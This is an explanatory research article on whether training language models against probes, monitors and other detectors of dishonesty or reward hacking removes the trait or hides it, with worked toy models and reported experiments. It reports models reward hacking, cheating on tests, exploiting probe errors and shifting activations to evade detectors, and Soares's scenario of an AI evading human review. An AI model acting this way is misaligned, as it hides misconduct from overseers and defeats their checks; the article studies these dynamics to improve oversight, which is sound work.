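# Training a neural network against a detector of a cognitive trait: is the trait removed, or does it move to a form that is harder to detect?

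## The question and the terms it needs

Training against a detector uses measurements taken inside a neural network to change how it works. The target is a *trait*, an internal computation that affects what the network does, such as representing that a statement is false while asserting it. Developers build a *detector*, a procedure that scores the trait from the network's internal state or its written reasoning, and then train the network to lower the score. Researchers have applied the method to dishonesty, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), invented facts, and reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). A low score at the end of training may mean that the network has lost the trait, or that the trait persists in a form the detector misses.

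In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fitted small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the internal states of Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, when it answered dishonestly from those when it answered honestly. The model then wrote new answers, the probes scored each token for dishonesty, and training adjusted the model to lower those scores. If the probes never flag dishonesty after such training, the model may have stopped asserting things that it represents as false, or it may still assert them with an internal state that no longer matches the pattern the probes detect. The probe scores alone can't show which of these happened.

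The worry that training against a detector will hide a trait instead of removing it goes back to *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of obstacles to building safe AI posted on LessWrong. In point 27, Yudkowsky argues that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts yields partly better thoughts and partly "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this worry into the rule that developers should train on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that method.

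### Activations, layers and probes

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers called *activations*. The list begins as a code for the token and passes through a stack of *layers*. The models examined in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) have between 28 and 64 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network that transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both add their results to the list, so after layer 20 it equals the original code plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Several parts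 can write the same information into the channel, which matters because a detector usually reads it at only one or a few points.

A *probe* is a classifier that predicts some property from the activations. To make one, researchers collect examples with known labels (this answer is honest, that one is not), record the activations at a chosen layer, and search for the weights that best separate the two groups. A linear probe computes

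score = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Take a toy network with three activations per token, and let w = (1.5, 1, −2) and b = −0.5. For h = (2, −1, 0.5) the score is 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a score above zero counts as dishonest, the probe fires.

Adding (2, 1, 2) to the activations changes all three numbers but leaves the score at 0.5, because 1.5·2 + 1·1 − 2·2 = 0. A linear probe measures position only along the direction of w, so changes at right angles to w don't affect the score. With thousands of activations per token, there are thousands of independent directions in which the state can change without moving the score. Non-linear probes are less limited because they first transform h and so can draw a curved boundary. Banks of probes that fire if any member does are also less limited.

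Probes are one kind of detector. In a comment under Byrnes (2026), *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, the author allows any detector that takes in activations and outputs numbers, including a team of researchers who pause the model, study its state for a week and rate it from 0 to 10 for scheming. A language model that grades another model's written reasoning is also a detector.

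The usual measure of a detector's quality is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector of dishonesty gives two dishonest answers scores of 0.5 and −0.2, and two honest answers scores of 0.1 and −1. Pairing each dishonest answer with each honest one gives four pairs, and the dishonest answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.75 if every score fell by 10, even though no answer would then exceed an alarm threshold of zero.

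An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards, not that the information has gone, and reversing the scores turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. Jayabahu gives an example. In a simple game, the model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on ally conversations cannot separate the true bit from the answer the game calls for, because the two always agree there. In rival conversations they are opposites. On a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that was rewarded in training for deceiving rivals, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, while a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The information was therefore still there, although the prompt states the bit outright, so the second probe may be detecting a stored copy of it rather than anything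 like a belief.

### How a score becomes a penalty

Training makes small changes to a network's weights, each in a direction that lowers a number called the loss. A *penalty* adds the detector to that number:

total loss = task loss + λ × detector score

The constant λ sets how much the score counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 0.1, lowering the score by 1 reduces the total loss as much as lowering the task loss by 0.1. With a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations is w, so the penalty pushes the activations along −w whatever the network is computing, whether or not it is lying.

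The Qwen experiment used a variant with a cut-off. Each probe adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + score) for every token, averaged over the tokens, so the penalty for the toy token above would be 1.5. The penalty reaches zero at a score of −1, and below that it no longer pushes the score down. Developers can also subtract the detector's score from the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model produces whole answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The detector then affects training only through the reward, and no gradient passes from the probe back into the activations.

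Training on a penalty alone could reduce the network's output to gibberish, which may score very low for dishonesty. Many experiments therefore add a *KL anchor*, a term that keeps the network's outputs close to those of the original network. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original network gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and the trained network gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Identical predictions give zero. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applies the anchor to ordinary, harmless requests, because anchoring the network on prompts that draw out lies would train it to keep lying. The anchor restrains only outputs, so the activations behind them can still change.

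Experiments also differ in whether the probe is updated as the network trains. A *frozen probe* keeps the same weights throughout. Experimenters repeatedly update a *refitted probe* during training to keep it matched to the network, starting each time either from its current weights or from scratch. They do this because of *drift*, the change in internal representations that any further training causes, with or without a penalty. Drift alone can make a frozen probe fail to detect a trait that the network still has.

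After training, researchers may fit a *fresh probe* from scratch on the network to see whether the trait is still readable. They may also use a *held-out detector*, one that they never used in training. A fresh probe can give a different result because the probe is new, even if the model has not changed. Jayabahu gave one unchanged model 14 differently worded system prompts. In rival conversations, probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs for the truth from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations.

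### What may have happened when the probe falls silent

*Removal* means the network no longer performs the computation or any equivalent of it. In the example, the model no longer asserts statements that it represents as false. *Relocation* means the network still performs an equivalent computation, but in a form or place that the original detector misses.

- The activations shift past the detector's threshold. Say that dishonest answers used to score about 0.5 and honest ones about −2, and that training lowers both by 1.5. Dishonest answers now score −1 and cost nothing, yet the probe ranks the two groups as well as it ever did. Lowering the alarm level would be enough to catch them.
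- The same information takes on a new encoding. It may lie along a different direction, where a fresh linear probe can find it, or in a non-linear pattern, where a linear probe may fail.
- The computation moves elsewhere: to layers the detector does not read, to other components, or between the activations and the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously even before any penalty applies. A direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

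Training can also change the outward behaviour but leave the aim intact. A model that used to mislead people with false statements might mislead them with true but selective ones. Byrnes describes a system with two plans for deceiving, only one of which triggers the alarm; a reward tied to the alarm would favour the other plan if it ever came up. Whether this counts as removal depends on how the experimenters defined the trait. The trait is gone if they defined it as "asserting what the model represents as false", but if they defined it as "trying to mislead", it has moved into conduct that the detector does not cover. The outcome can also be mixed, with some of the computation gone and the rest re-encoded.

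### Present, used, and visible in behaviour

Whether the network contains the information, whether it uses that information, and whether its behaviour has changed are separate questions. People often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Probes give evidence about whether a trait is present in the network. A probe's success is stronger evidence than its failure, since a failed probe may be too weak or look in the wrong place. But a very flexible probe may succeed by memorising its training examples. To check for this, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes fitting the same kind of probe to random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real probe.

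Belinkov's larger complaint is that researchers fit the probe after the network has finished training, so a good score doesn't show whether the network relies on what the probe found. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers i, j and k and computes the internal values i + j, i + j + k, and k. It then multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results to get its output. For the input (2, 3, 4), the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, but changing that value from 5 to 1,000 leaves the output at 9 because the network multiplies it by 0.

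Testing whether a network uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from the activations and measures the effect on the network's main task. For a linear probe, the simplest version subtracts the part of h that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. If performance drops, the network was probably using the removed information, although an imprecise removal can also damage other information. If performance holds, the network may still use the property, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it may rely on another copy of the information. A complementary test, activation patching, takes the part of the activations that the probe reads on one input, copies it into the network's activations on another input, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

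To show that a trait has moved, one must also show what the model uses the detected information for. A model generally has to represent that a premise is false in order to challenge it, so an honest model may carry the same information about truth as a dishonest one. If a newly trained probe can still tell true from false after the model's training, that is therefore only weak evidence that dishonesty has moved. Even a probe for dishonesty may show only that the model can recognise dishonest text that someone else wrote.

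Behaviour has to be measured separately. The Qwen experiment used MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts the belief it states in response to a different prompt. Such tests can show that a model lies in response to some prompts, but not that no prompt would make it lie.

The table shows what each outcome would typically look like once the original probe no longer detects the trait. The readings can be identical whether the network has lost the trait or pursues the same aim in a new way.

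| Outcome | Fresh linear probe, same layer | False assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | May still find the information | Stop |
| Shift past the threshold | Finds it, as does the original probe at a lower alarm level | Continue |
| New encoding | Finds it if the encoding is linear, may fail otherwise | Continue |
| Move to other layers, components or text | May fail here and succeed elsewhere | Continue |
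| Changed behaviour, same aim | May still find the information | Stop, while the model misleads by other means |

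## Why a penalty might favour traits that are harder to detect

Point 26 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* supposes that researchers can read a medium-strength network well enough to see that it is planning to kill them. Yudkowsky says this knowledge would not show them how to build a stronger network without such plans. The obvious next step is to train the network until the detector finds no more bad plans. Point 27 gives a reason why this may fail: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The full argument has four premises.

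1. The trait helps the network with its task, so the task loss alone would keep it.
2. The detector responds to some feature that usually accompanies the trait, but the trait could exist without that feature.
3. Training favours any change that lowers the total loss.
4. The detector's score falls if the trait weakens, and it also falls if the trait stays and loses the feature.

It follows that the penalty pushes the network towards having less of the trait and towards a less detectable form of it. This conclusion depends on all four premises. For instance, if the trait didn't help with the task, the network could lose it without performing worse.

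In a toy model, the detector's score is a × v, where a is the amount of the trait and v is its visibility, meaning the score that each unit of the trait produces. With a = 10 and v = 0.8, the score is 8. Halving either the trait or its visibility lowers the score to 4. The total loss contains only the product, so both changes lower it equally.

A penalty of λav pushes down on the amount of the trait, a, with strength λv, and on its visibility, v, with strength λa, so a fall in either one weakens the pressure on the other. Once the trait is nearly invisible, there is almost no pressure to remove it. Likewise, a network that has nearly lost the trait gains little by hiding the rest.

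The argument shows that hiding is possible and that the penalty pushes towards it, but experiments are needed to find out how often networks hide a trait, and how soon. Yudkowsky says only that the penalty "partially" favours hiding. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, accepts the argument but points out that different methods may reduce misalignment and interpretability at very different speeds. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found signs of pressure both to remove the trait and to hide it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. The more the penalty dominated the reward, the less often the model ended up reward hacking (a correlation of −0.65). But a more dominant penalty also went with larger activation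 shifts that lowered a probe's score, though this correlation was weaker (0.24 in magnitude).

### Comparing the costs

Which change training produces depends partly on how much each one would reduce task performance. The numbers in this table are invented. "Remove" means that the network drops the trait and puts nothing in its place. In a trait-free solution, the network also drops the trait, but it does the task well in another way.

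| Option | Task loss | Score | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the trait | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Relocate it | 1.10 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| Remove it | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Trait-free solution | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Suppose at first that removing the trait always worsens task performance. Relocating the trait adds 0.10 to the task loss and reduces the penalty by 0.8λ, so it gives a lower total loss than keeping the trait once λ passes 0.125. Removing the trait adds a further 0.40 to the task loss and eliminates the remaining 0.2λ, so it gives the lowest total once λ passes 2. A weak penalty therefore changes nothing, a moderate one favours relocation and a strong one favours removal. A strong penalty favours removal only because the relocated trait still scores 0.2 on the detector. If it scored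 zero, the total loss would be 1.10 for relocation and 1.50 for removal at every λ, so no penalty, however large, would favour removal.

The result changes if a trait-free solution has a low task loss. At a task loss of 1.05, this solution is better than keeping the trait from λ = 0.05 onwards, and relocating the trait is never the best option. But if its task loss were 1.20, relocation would again be the best option between λ = 0.125 and λ = 0.5.

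In an experiment by Wong and colleagues, a model earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so an undetected cheat earns 3.5. If a monitor catches nine cheats in ten and deducts 3.0 for each, cheating earns 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average. Trying to solve the problem earns about 1.25, given a success rate of roughly 35% and some penalties for false alarms. The researchers simulated this monitor by flipping correct labels at random, so its errors had no pattern for the model to learn. At 70% or 90% accuracy, such monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and language-model judges that were equally or more accurate before training. This suggests that a detector's average accuracy matters less than whether the model can learn to exploit its errors.

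Working from evolutionary theory, Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives the conditions under which a penalty favours concealment. An agent earns 1 for completing a task and loses that reward if a monitor catches it cheating. Let D be the chance of catching open cheating and d the lower chance of catching hidden cheating. Any cheating costs k and hiding it costs a further c, while honest work on a solvable task costs e. If the agent thinks that the task is impossible with probability p, the expected payoffs are:

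open cheating = 1 − D − k

hidden cheating = 1 − d − k − c

honest work = (1 − p)(1 − e)

Hidden cheating has a higher net reward than open cheating when the penalty it avoids, D − d, is greater than the effort of hiding, c. With the invented values D = 0.9, d = 0.2, k = c = 0.05 and e = 0.2, the net reward is 0.05 for open cheating and 0.70 for hidden cheating. Honest work earns 0.80 on a task that the agent is sure it can solve, so in that case the penalty works as the developers intended. But if the agent thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the task is impossible, hidden cheating has the highest expected net reward.

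Hochberg also considers a fine on top of the lost reward. The fine widens the advantage of hidden over open cheating, because open cheating incurs it more often. A large enough fine can still make both worse than giving up. In the example, the fine would have to exceed 3.5 times the reward, assuming that the monitor never flags honest work. In Hochberg's own example, the figure is 8.7. The developers couldn't work out the right fine from the monitor's flags, because the right fine depends on how much hidden cheating the monitor misses.

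These results come from a model with made-up costs, and Hochberg found a different pattern in published training runs. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) trained coding models against deception probes at several penalty strengths. Hochberg counted the runs in which the share of visible tests passed was more than 30 percentage points above the share of all tests passed, a sign that the code works for the visible tests and little else. Such gaps appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, 46 of 86 at strength 1, 31 of 90 at strength 3 and 13 of 90 at strength 10. A small gap doesn't prove honesty, since code that fails every test has no gap either. Still, the counts don't support the idea that a bigger penalty mostly produces more concealment. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that a strong penalty, combined with a strong KL anchor, can produce honest behaviour.

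Developers can also change the losses themselves. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) makes it a principle not to fight gradient descent. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for reading and editing networks, gives the example of a model trained on simple maths written in pirate talk, which teaches it both better maths and a habit of talking like a pirate. Developers might try to stop the habit by removing the part of each training update that lies along the model's known directions for pirate talk. According to Goodfire, this fails because pirate talk still helps the model fit the data, so the model learns another way to express it. In terms of the table, every option without the trait still has a high task loss. Goodfire concedes that plain training through a probe teaches a model to fool the probe, but reports that some changes to how gradients flow have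 held up in its own experiments so far.

Two of Hochberg's remedies work on the same principle. Developers can make the test files read-only and score code on tests that the agent never sees. If that closes every loophole, cheating earns no reward whether or not a monitor catches it, and hiding it is only a further disadvantage. Developers can also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, so that it can earn reward without cheating on tasks where it previously could not. In the example above, this reward would have to exceed the 0.70 that hidden cheating earns. Developers would also have to check some of the reports, or the agent could collect the reward on tasks that it was able to solve.

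### What gradient descent reaches first

Comparing the finished options may not predict where training ends, because gradient descent moves in small steps from the network's current state and may never reach the best option. This happened in Hochberg's simulations of a single network trained on all tasks together. Rewards for honest reports were high enough to make reporting the best choice on impossible tasks. But when these rewards were introduced at the same time as the penalty, honest reports had still not replaced hidden cheating by the end of training in about half of the runs with plain gradient steps and in all runs with Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Introducing the rewards at the beginning of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

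*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives the same reason why adding a probe's score directly to the loss is likely to fail. Reward hacking is probably a complicated behaviour that involves parts throughout the network, whereas the probe measures a single direction. Training can therefore lower the score more easily by slightly rotating one representation than by rebuilding large circuits.

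The easy change can be small, as the toy probe from the previous section shows. Its weights are w = (1.5, 1, −2), and the example activations scored 0.5. The penalty in the Qwen experiment stops at −1, so the score has to fall by 1.5. The smallest shift that does this is −1.5w/‖w‖², or about (−0.31, −0.21, 0.41). A layer can add these three constants to its output without changing the computation that produced the trait, though later layers may need slight adjustments.

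The relative speed of the two changes also determines what remains when the penalty reaches zero. Under the penalty λav, with no task loss, the trait's strength a and its visibility v both fall. If both start at 1 and visibility changes r times as fast as the trait, gradient descent keeps a² − v²/r constant. For r = 4 the constant is 0.75, so when visibility reaches zero the trait is still at √0.75, or 87% of its original strength. If the trait instead changes four times as fast as visibility, the trait disappears while visibility is still at 87% of its original level.

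It isn't obvious whether a model usually learns to give up a trait or to hide it first. Zvi, writing about monitors that read a model's reasoning, expects the model to give up the misbehaviour first. He thinks fooling the monitor is the best solution for the model but is harder to find. Light pressure would therefore bring real improvement, and concealment would come only with much more training.

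*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* reaches a similar conclusion for probes that affect only the reward, since training then reinforces answers that the model already produces. If an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 answers, very few of the other 16 are misses, so nearly all the reinforcement goes to behaviour without the trait. This holds only while misses remain rare. Suppose a batch contains 50 honest answers and 2 in which the probe missed the trait. If the missed answers do better on the task, and their ratio to the honest ones grows by half each round, they will be as common as the honest ones after about eight rounds. If the honest answers do better, the misses die out. When Wong and colleagues penalised a model through its reward, it first exploited the probe's existing errors, and shifted its activations only after reward hacking had become common. *In (highly contingent!)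 defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues that the pressure on the detector may be weaker still where the reward does not update the part of the system that the detector reads.

In February 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind drew a more hopeful lesson from the path of least resistance. Nanda argues that an intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well at the task, but if a good alternative exists, it only has to be robust enough to outweigh training's bias against that alternative. In the table, giving up the trait adds 0.50 to the task loss when there is no trait-free solution, so even perfect hiding would have to add more than 0.50 to the loss before the network did better by giving up the trait. When there is a trait-free solution, hiding only has to add more than 0.05. Nanda presents this as an intuition that needs testing, and it is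 hard to apply because developers seldom know how strongly training disfavours the behaviour they want.

Developers can sometimes make it easier for a model to learn to solve problems without cheating. Wong and colleagues trained their model on three sets of coding problems, of which it could at first solve 20%, 38% and 49%. With no monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. When the model did cheat on the easiest set, it started about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easy problems from 400 to 800 steps made only minor differences, so the easier problems did not merely delay the cheating. Monitored runs also cheated less on easier problems. However, easier problems may not be available for the tasks that matter most, since developers often want a model to learn things it can barely do yet.

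### How deep a feature the detector reads

How easily a network can move a trait to a form that the detector misses depends on what the detector measures. The network can change an incidental feature, such as word choice, without losing anything, but changing a feature that the trait's computation relies on also damages the trait. Some people who reject a blanket ban on training against detectors therefore ask whether the detected feature is harder to change than the misbehaviour.

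*HACKTRACE* (2026) offers some evidence from a model that learns to write code. In one arm, the penalty came from a simple text classifier that scores the final files by the words in them. Between steps 121 and 240, 46% of the training answers that passed the tests were cheats, compared with 1.5% when the penalty came from the paper's own detector. The text classifier's AUROC on the model's current answers was between 0.13 and 0.18, so it generally scored honest code as more suspicious than cheating code. This fits the view that shallow detectors fail sooner, but a word-based classifier is crude in other ways too, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

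Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that deception is not a simple property of thoughts that training can delete. If misleading its operators would serve an AI's goals, that is a fact about the world, and the AI will have more ways to discover it as it gets better at discovering facts in general. Soares gives the example of an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory. Long instructions cause delays because people review them, but training has blocked all thoughts about avoiding review. The AI notices that its reasoning keeps stalling, so it restates the scheduling problem as an abstract graph, a technique that has worked well in strategy games, and solves it in that form, which the block does not cover. The solution is to send the long request on a particular weekday, after a dozen smaller ones, and no single step in reaching it looks deceptive.

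Soares calls the story unlikely and too specific, and it is a thought experiment, not evidence about existing models. It does show a limit of deeper detectors. A detector that fired whenever the AI restated a problem in another form would catch this plan, but penalising that skill would cripple the AI's reasoning in general. In the table's terms, a deeper detector makes relocation harder, and past some depth it makes the trait-free solution harder too. One of the two remedies Soares describes is to build the AI so that deceiving its operators would not in fact serve its goals. That resembles Goodfire's principle, since it removes the reason for the trait instead of blocking one route to it.

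### Repeated rounds

Soares's AI becomes more capable after the penalty has taken effect. Developers may create the same situation by alternating between training for capability and penalising the faults that their detectors find. Each round of penalties removes detectable traits, and the next round of capability training starts from a network that still contains any traits that the detectors missed.

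Suppose that each round of capability training produces ten harmful habits, and that a penalty then removes the nine that the detector catches. If each round's habits are unrelated to earlier ones, ten rounds leave ten hidden habits, the same number that would remain if the network were penalised once, after all hundred had appeared. Repeated penalties make matters worse only if the surviving habits influence which habits appear next. If the second ten are variants of the one that escaped, and half of them inherit whatever made it hard to detect, the detector catches five instead of nine. A single round of penalties after capability training would then be safer than many rounds during it. Whether new habits in a network develop from earlier ones in this way is an empirical question.

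Hochberg finds precedents in biology. The immune system destroys tumour cells that it recognises, which can favour those it doesn't. Ofria ran self-copying computer programs and eliminated those that copied themselves faster than their parents in a separate test. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. Hochberg acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A model has no genes and does not reproduce, and because its behaviours share weights, a penalty on one can change others. Another difference makes hiding more likely. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves towards whatever lowers the loss, so it can create a hidden form of a trait as well as preserve one that arose by chance.

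Training can favour traits that are harder to detect even without an explicit penalty. If developers repair only the loopholes that their monitors reveal, the loopholes that remain are the ones the monitors miss. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards of flagged training samples unchanged because changing them could select for concealment. The same concern motivates proposals to keep some detectors out of training. Nanda is especially wary of refitting a probe every hundred steps or so. A frozen probe penalises one direction, and a fresh probe may still work afterwards, but repeated refitting creates pressure against representing the trait in any form a probe can detect.

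Selection of this kind can take a long time to show. In Hochberg's model, the time before hidden cheating overtakes open cheating on impossible tasks is

τ = ln(y₁/y₂) / [s × q × (D − d − c)]

where y₁ and y₂ are the initial frequencies of open and hidden cheating, s is the learning rate and q is the share of tasks that are impossible. Because of the logarithm, rarity delays the change less than one might expect: if hidden cheating starts out a thousand times rarer than open cheating, the wait is only three times as long as if it starts ten times rarer. In one simulation the agent could not tell which tasks were impossible, and 30% of them were. Honest work became nearly universal after the penalty began, and hidden cheating took over only later.

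## What can be hidden from a detector and still be used

A relocated trait escapes the penalty entirely if it scores zero on the detector but still affects the network's behaviour. Whether this is possible depends on the detector. A small neural network may detect a trait that a linear probe misses, and a detector that reads more of the trained network may detect one that both miss, so "hard to detect" always means hard for some class of detectors.

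### Information that a detector can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with encrypted messages, which in Shannon's information theory contain full information about the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The messages are almost useless to anyone else, so Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a family V of permitted detectors, such as all linear probes.

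Each detector assigns a probability to the trait being present. Its surprise on a case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest average surprise about the trait Z that a detector in V can reach without the activations h, and H_V(Z | h) the lowest it can reach with them. The usable information is the difference:

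I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

Suppose the trait is present in half of all cases. Without the activations, a detector does best by always guessing 0.5, which gives an average surprise of 1 bit. Suppose that with the activations, the best detector in the family V always assigns 90% probability to one answer and is right nine times in ten. Its average surprise is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, so the activations hold 0.53 bits of usable information for that family. Adding detectors to V never lowers this figure, as long as V already includes every constant guess. If V contains all possible functions, the figure is Shannon's mutual information, which is zero only when the trait and the activations are statistically independent.

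Processing data can never increase the Shannon information it carries, but it can increase the usable information, as decryption does. Each layer of a network is a processing step, so a trait that no linear probe can detect at layer 10 may be easy for one to detect at layer 11.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) measured such an increase in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They used an existing method to edit activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, so that the average and spread for toxic prompts matched those for non-toxic ones. Newly trained probes then detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% on the unedited activations. When they reversed the edit, newly trained probes reached 84.9%. Because the edit was invertible, it kept all the information and only made it harder for those probes to use.

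### When no linear probe beats a guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average activations are the same for cases with the trait and cases without it. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. The usual losses for training probes are convex.

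One direction of the proof uses little more than that definition. For any linear probe, we can replace each case's score with the average score of its group, either the cases with the trait or the cases without it. Because the loss is convex, this does not raise the average loss. Because the probe is linear, a group's average score is also the score of its average activations. If the two groups have the same average activations, every case now has the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. The original probe's loss was at least as high, so it was no better than a constant guess.

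Conversely, suppose the averages differ by d. If a linear probe starts from the best constant guess and is given small weights along d, the usual logarithmic loss at first falls in proportion to p(1 − p)‖d‖², where p is the share of cases with the trait. Some linear probe therefore beats the constant guess.

LEACE makes the averages coincide while changing the activations as little as possible. On BERT, an early language model, it reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting a person's gender from a short biography, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues also used it to erase parts of speech at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on linearly readable information about grammar. But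 its training had not penalised storing information in that form, so the result doesn't show how a penalised network would store the same information.

The theorem concerns loss, and other measures can behave differently. Suppose a linear probe gives every case without the trait a score of 0, and gives three quarters of the cases with the trait a score of 1 and the rest a score of −3. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen case with the trait outscores one without it three times in four, so the AUROC is 0.75. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe fitted as well as possible to data with equal averages gives every case the same score, so its AUROC on that data is 0.5 by construction. The fitted probe can therefore miss a ranking that another linear score would reveal.

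### A trait stored as a product

Suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 at random, and the trait is their product, z = a·b.

| a | b | z |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

The average of (a, b) is (0, 0) both for the two cases with z = +1 and for the two with z = −1. By the theorem, the best linear probe gives every case a 50% chance of z = +1, and the usable information for linear probes is zero. A detector that multiplies a and b gets z right every time, so the usable information is 1 bit for a family of detectors that includes it.

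Later layers can do this multiplication with two ordinary neurons that pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. One neuron receives a + b and the other −a − b. Their outputs sum to 2 if a and b are equal and to 0 otherwise, so subtracting 1 gives z.

A network may not need those neurons. A language model's last step computes a linear score for every possible token and makes the highest-scoring token the most likely. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that four tokens are enough. If their weights are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), each token wins in exactly one row of the table, so the winner reveals z. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a last step with only two options can't leak a trait this way, but language models choose among many thousands of tokens.

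When z = a·b, neither a nor b alone gives any clue to z. b works like the key to a message encrypted as a. If a is stored at one token and b at another, a detector that reads only one of the two tokens can't do better than guessing, however powerful it is. If z = a·b·c, even two of the numbers together give no clue to z, so a detector limited to products of pairs also fails.

The trait becomes readable again once researchers know b. When b = +1, z equals a, and when b = −1, z equals −a, so a linear probe can read the trait perfectly within either group, but the two patterns cancel when the groups are pooled. Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals works this way because the right answer is the secret bit multiplied by +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. He and colleagues found a less tidy case in hospital chest X-rays. After using LEACE to erase from the images' activations whether a patient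 had a chest tube, they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Checking within subgroups is an easy safeguard, but it works only if researchers know which subgroups matter.

In real language models, a product may not stay this well hidden. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong post from January 2024, reports that linear probes can often read the "exclusive or" of two features (a·b in our notation), even when the combination seems useless to the model. One commenter suggests that models compute a slightly differently when b is present, which leaves a linear trace of the combination. Another commenter, testing a different model, reached more than 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the combination. The 75% is weak evidence of such a trace, because a probe that predicts z = +1 only when a + b exceeds 1 gets three of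 the four rows right. If these traces are common, a network trained against a linear probe would have to suppress them as well as store the trait as a product.

### Experiments on erasing attributes

Much of the evidence on what detectors miss comes from research on fairness, where the aim is to keep attributes such as gender or race out of a classifier's decisions. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to predict whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative. At the same time a second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race from the network's activations, and training pushed the network to make the adversary fail. The adversary was thus a kind of refitted probe. (The race labels were estimates based on location and wording.)

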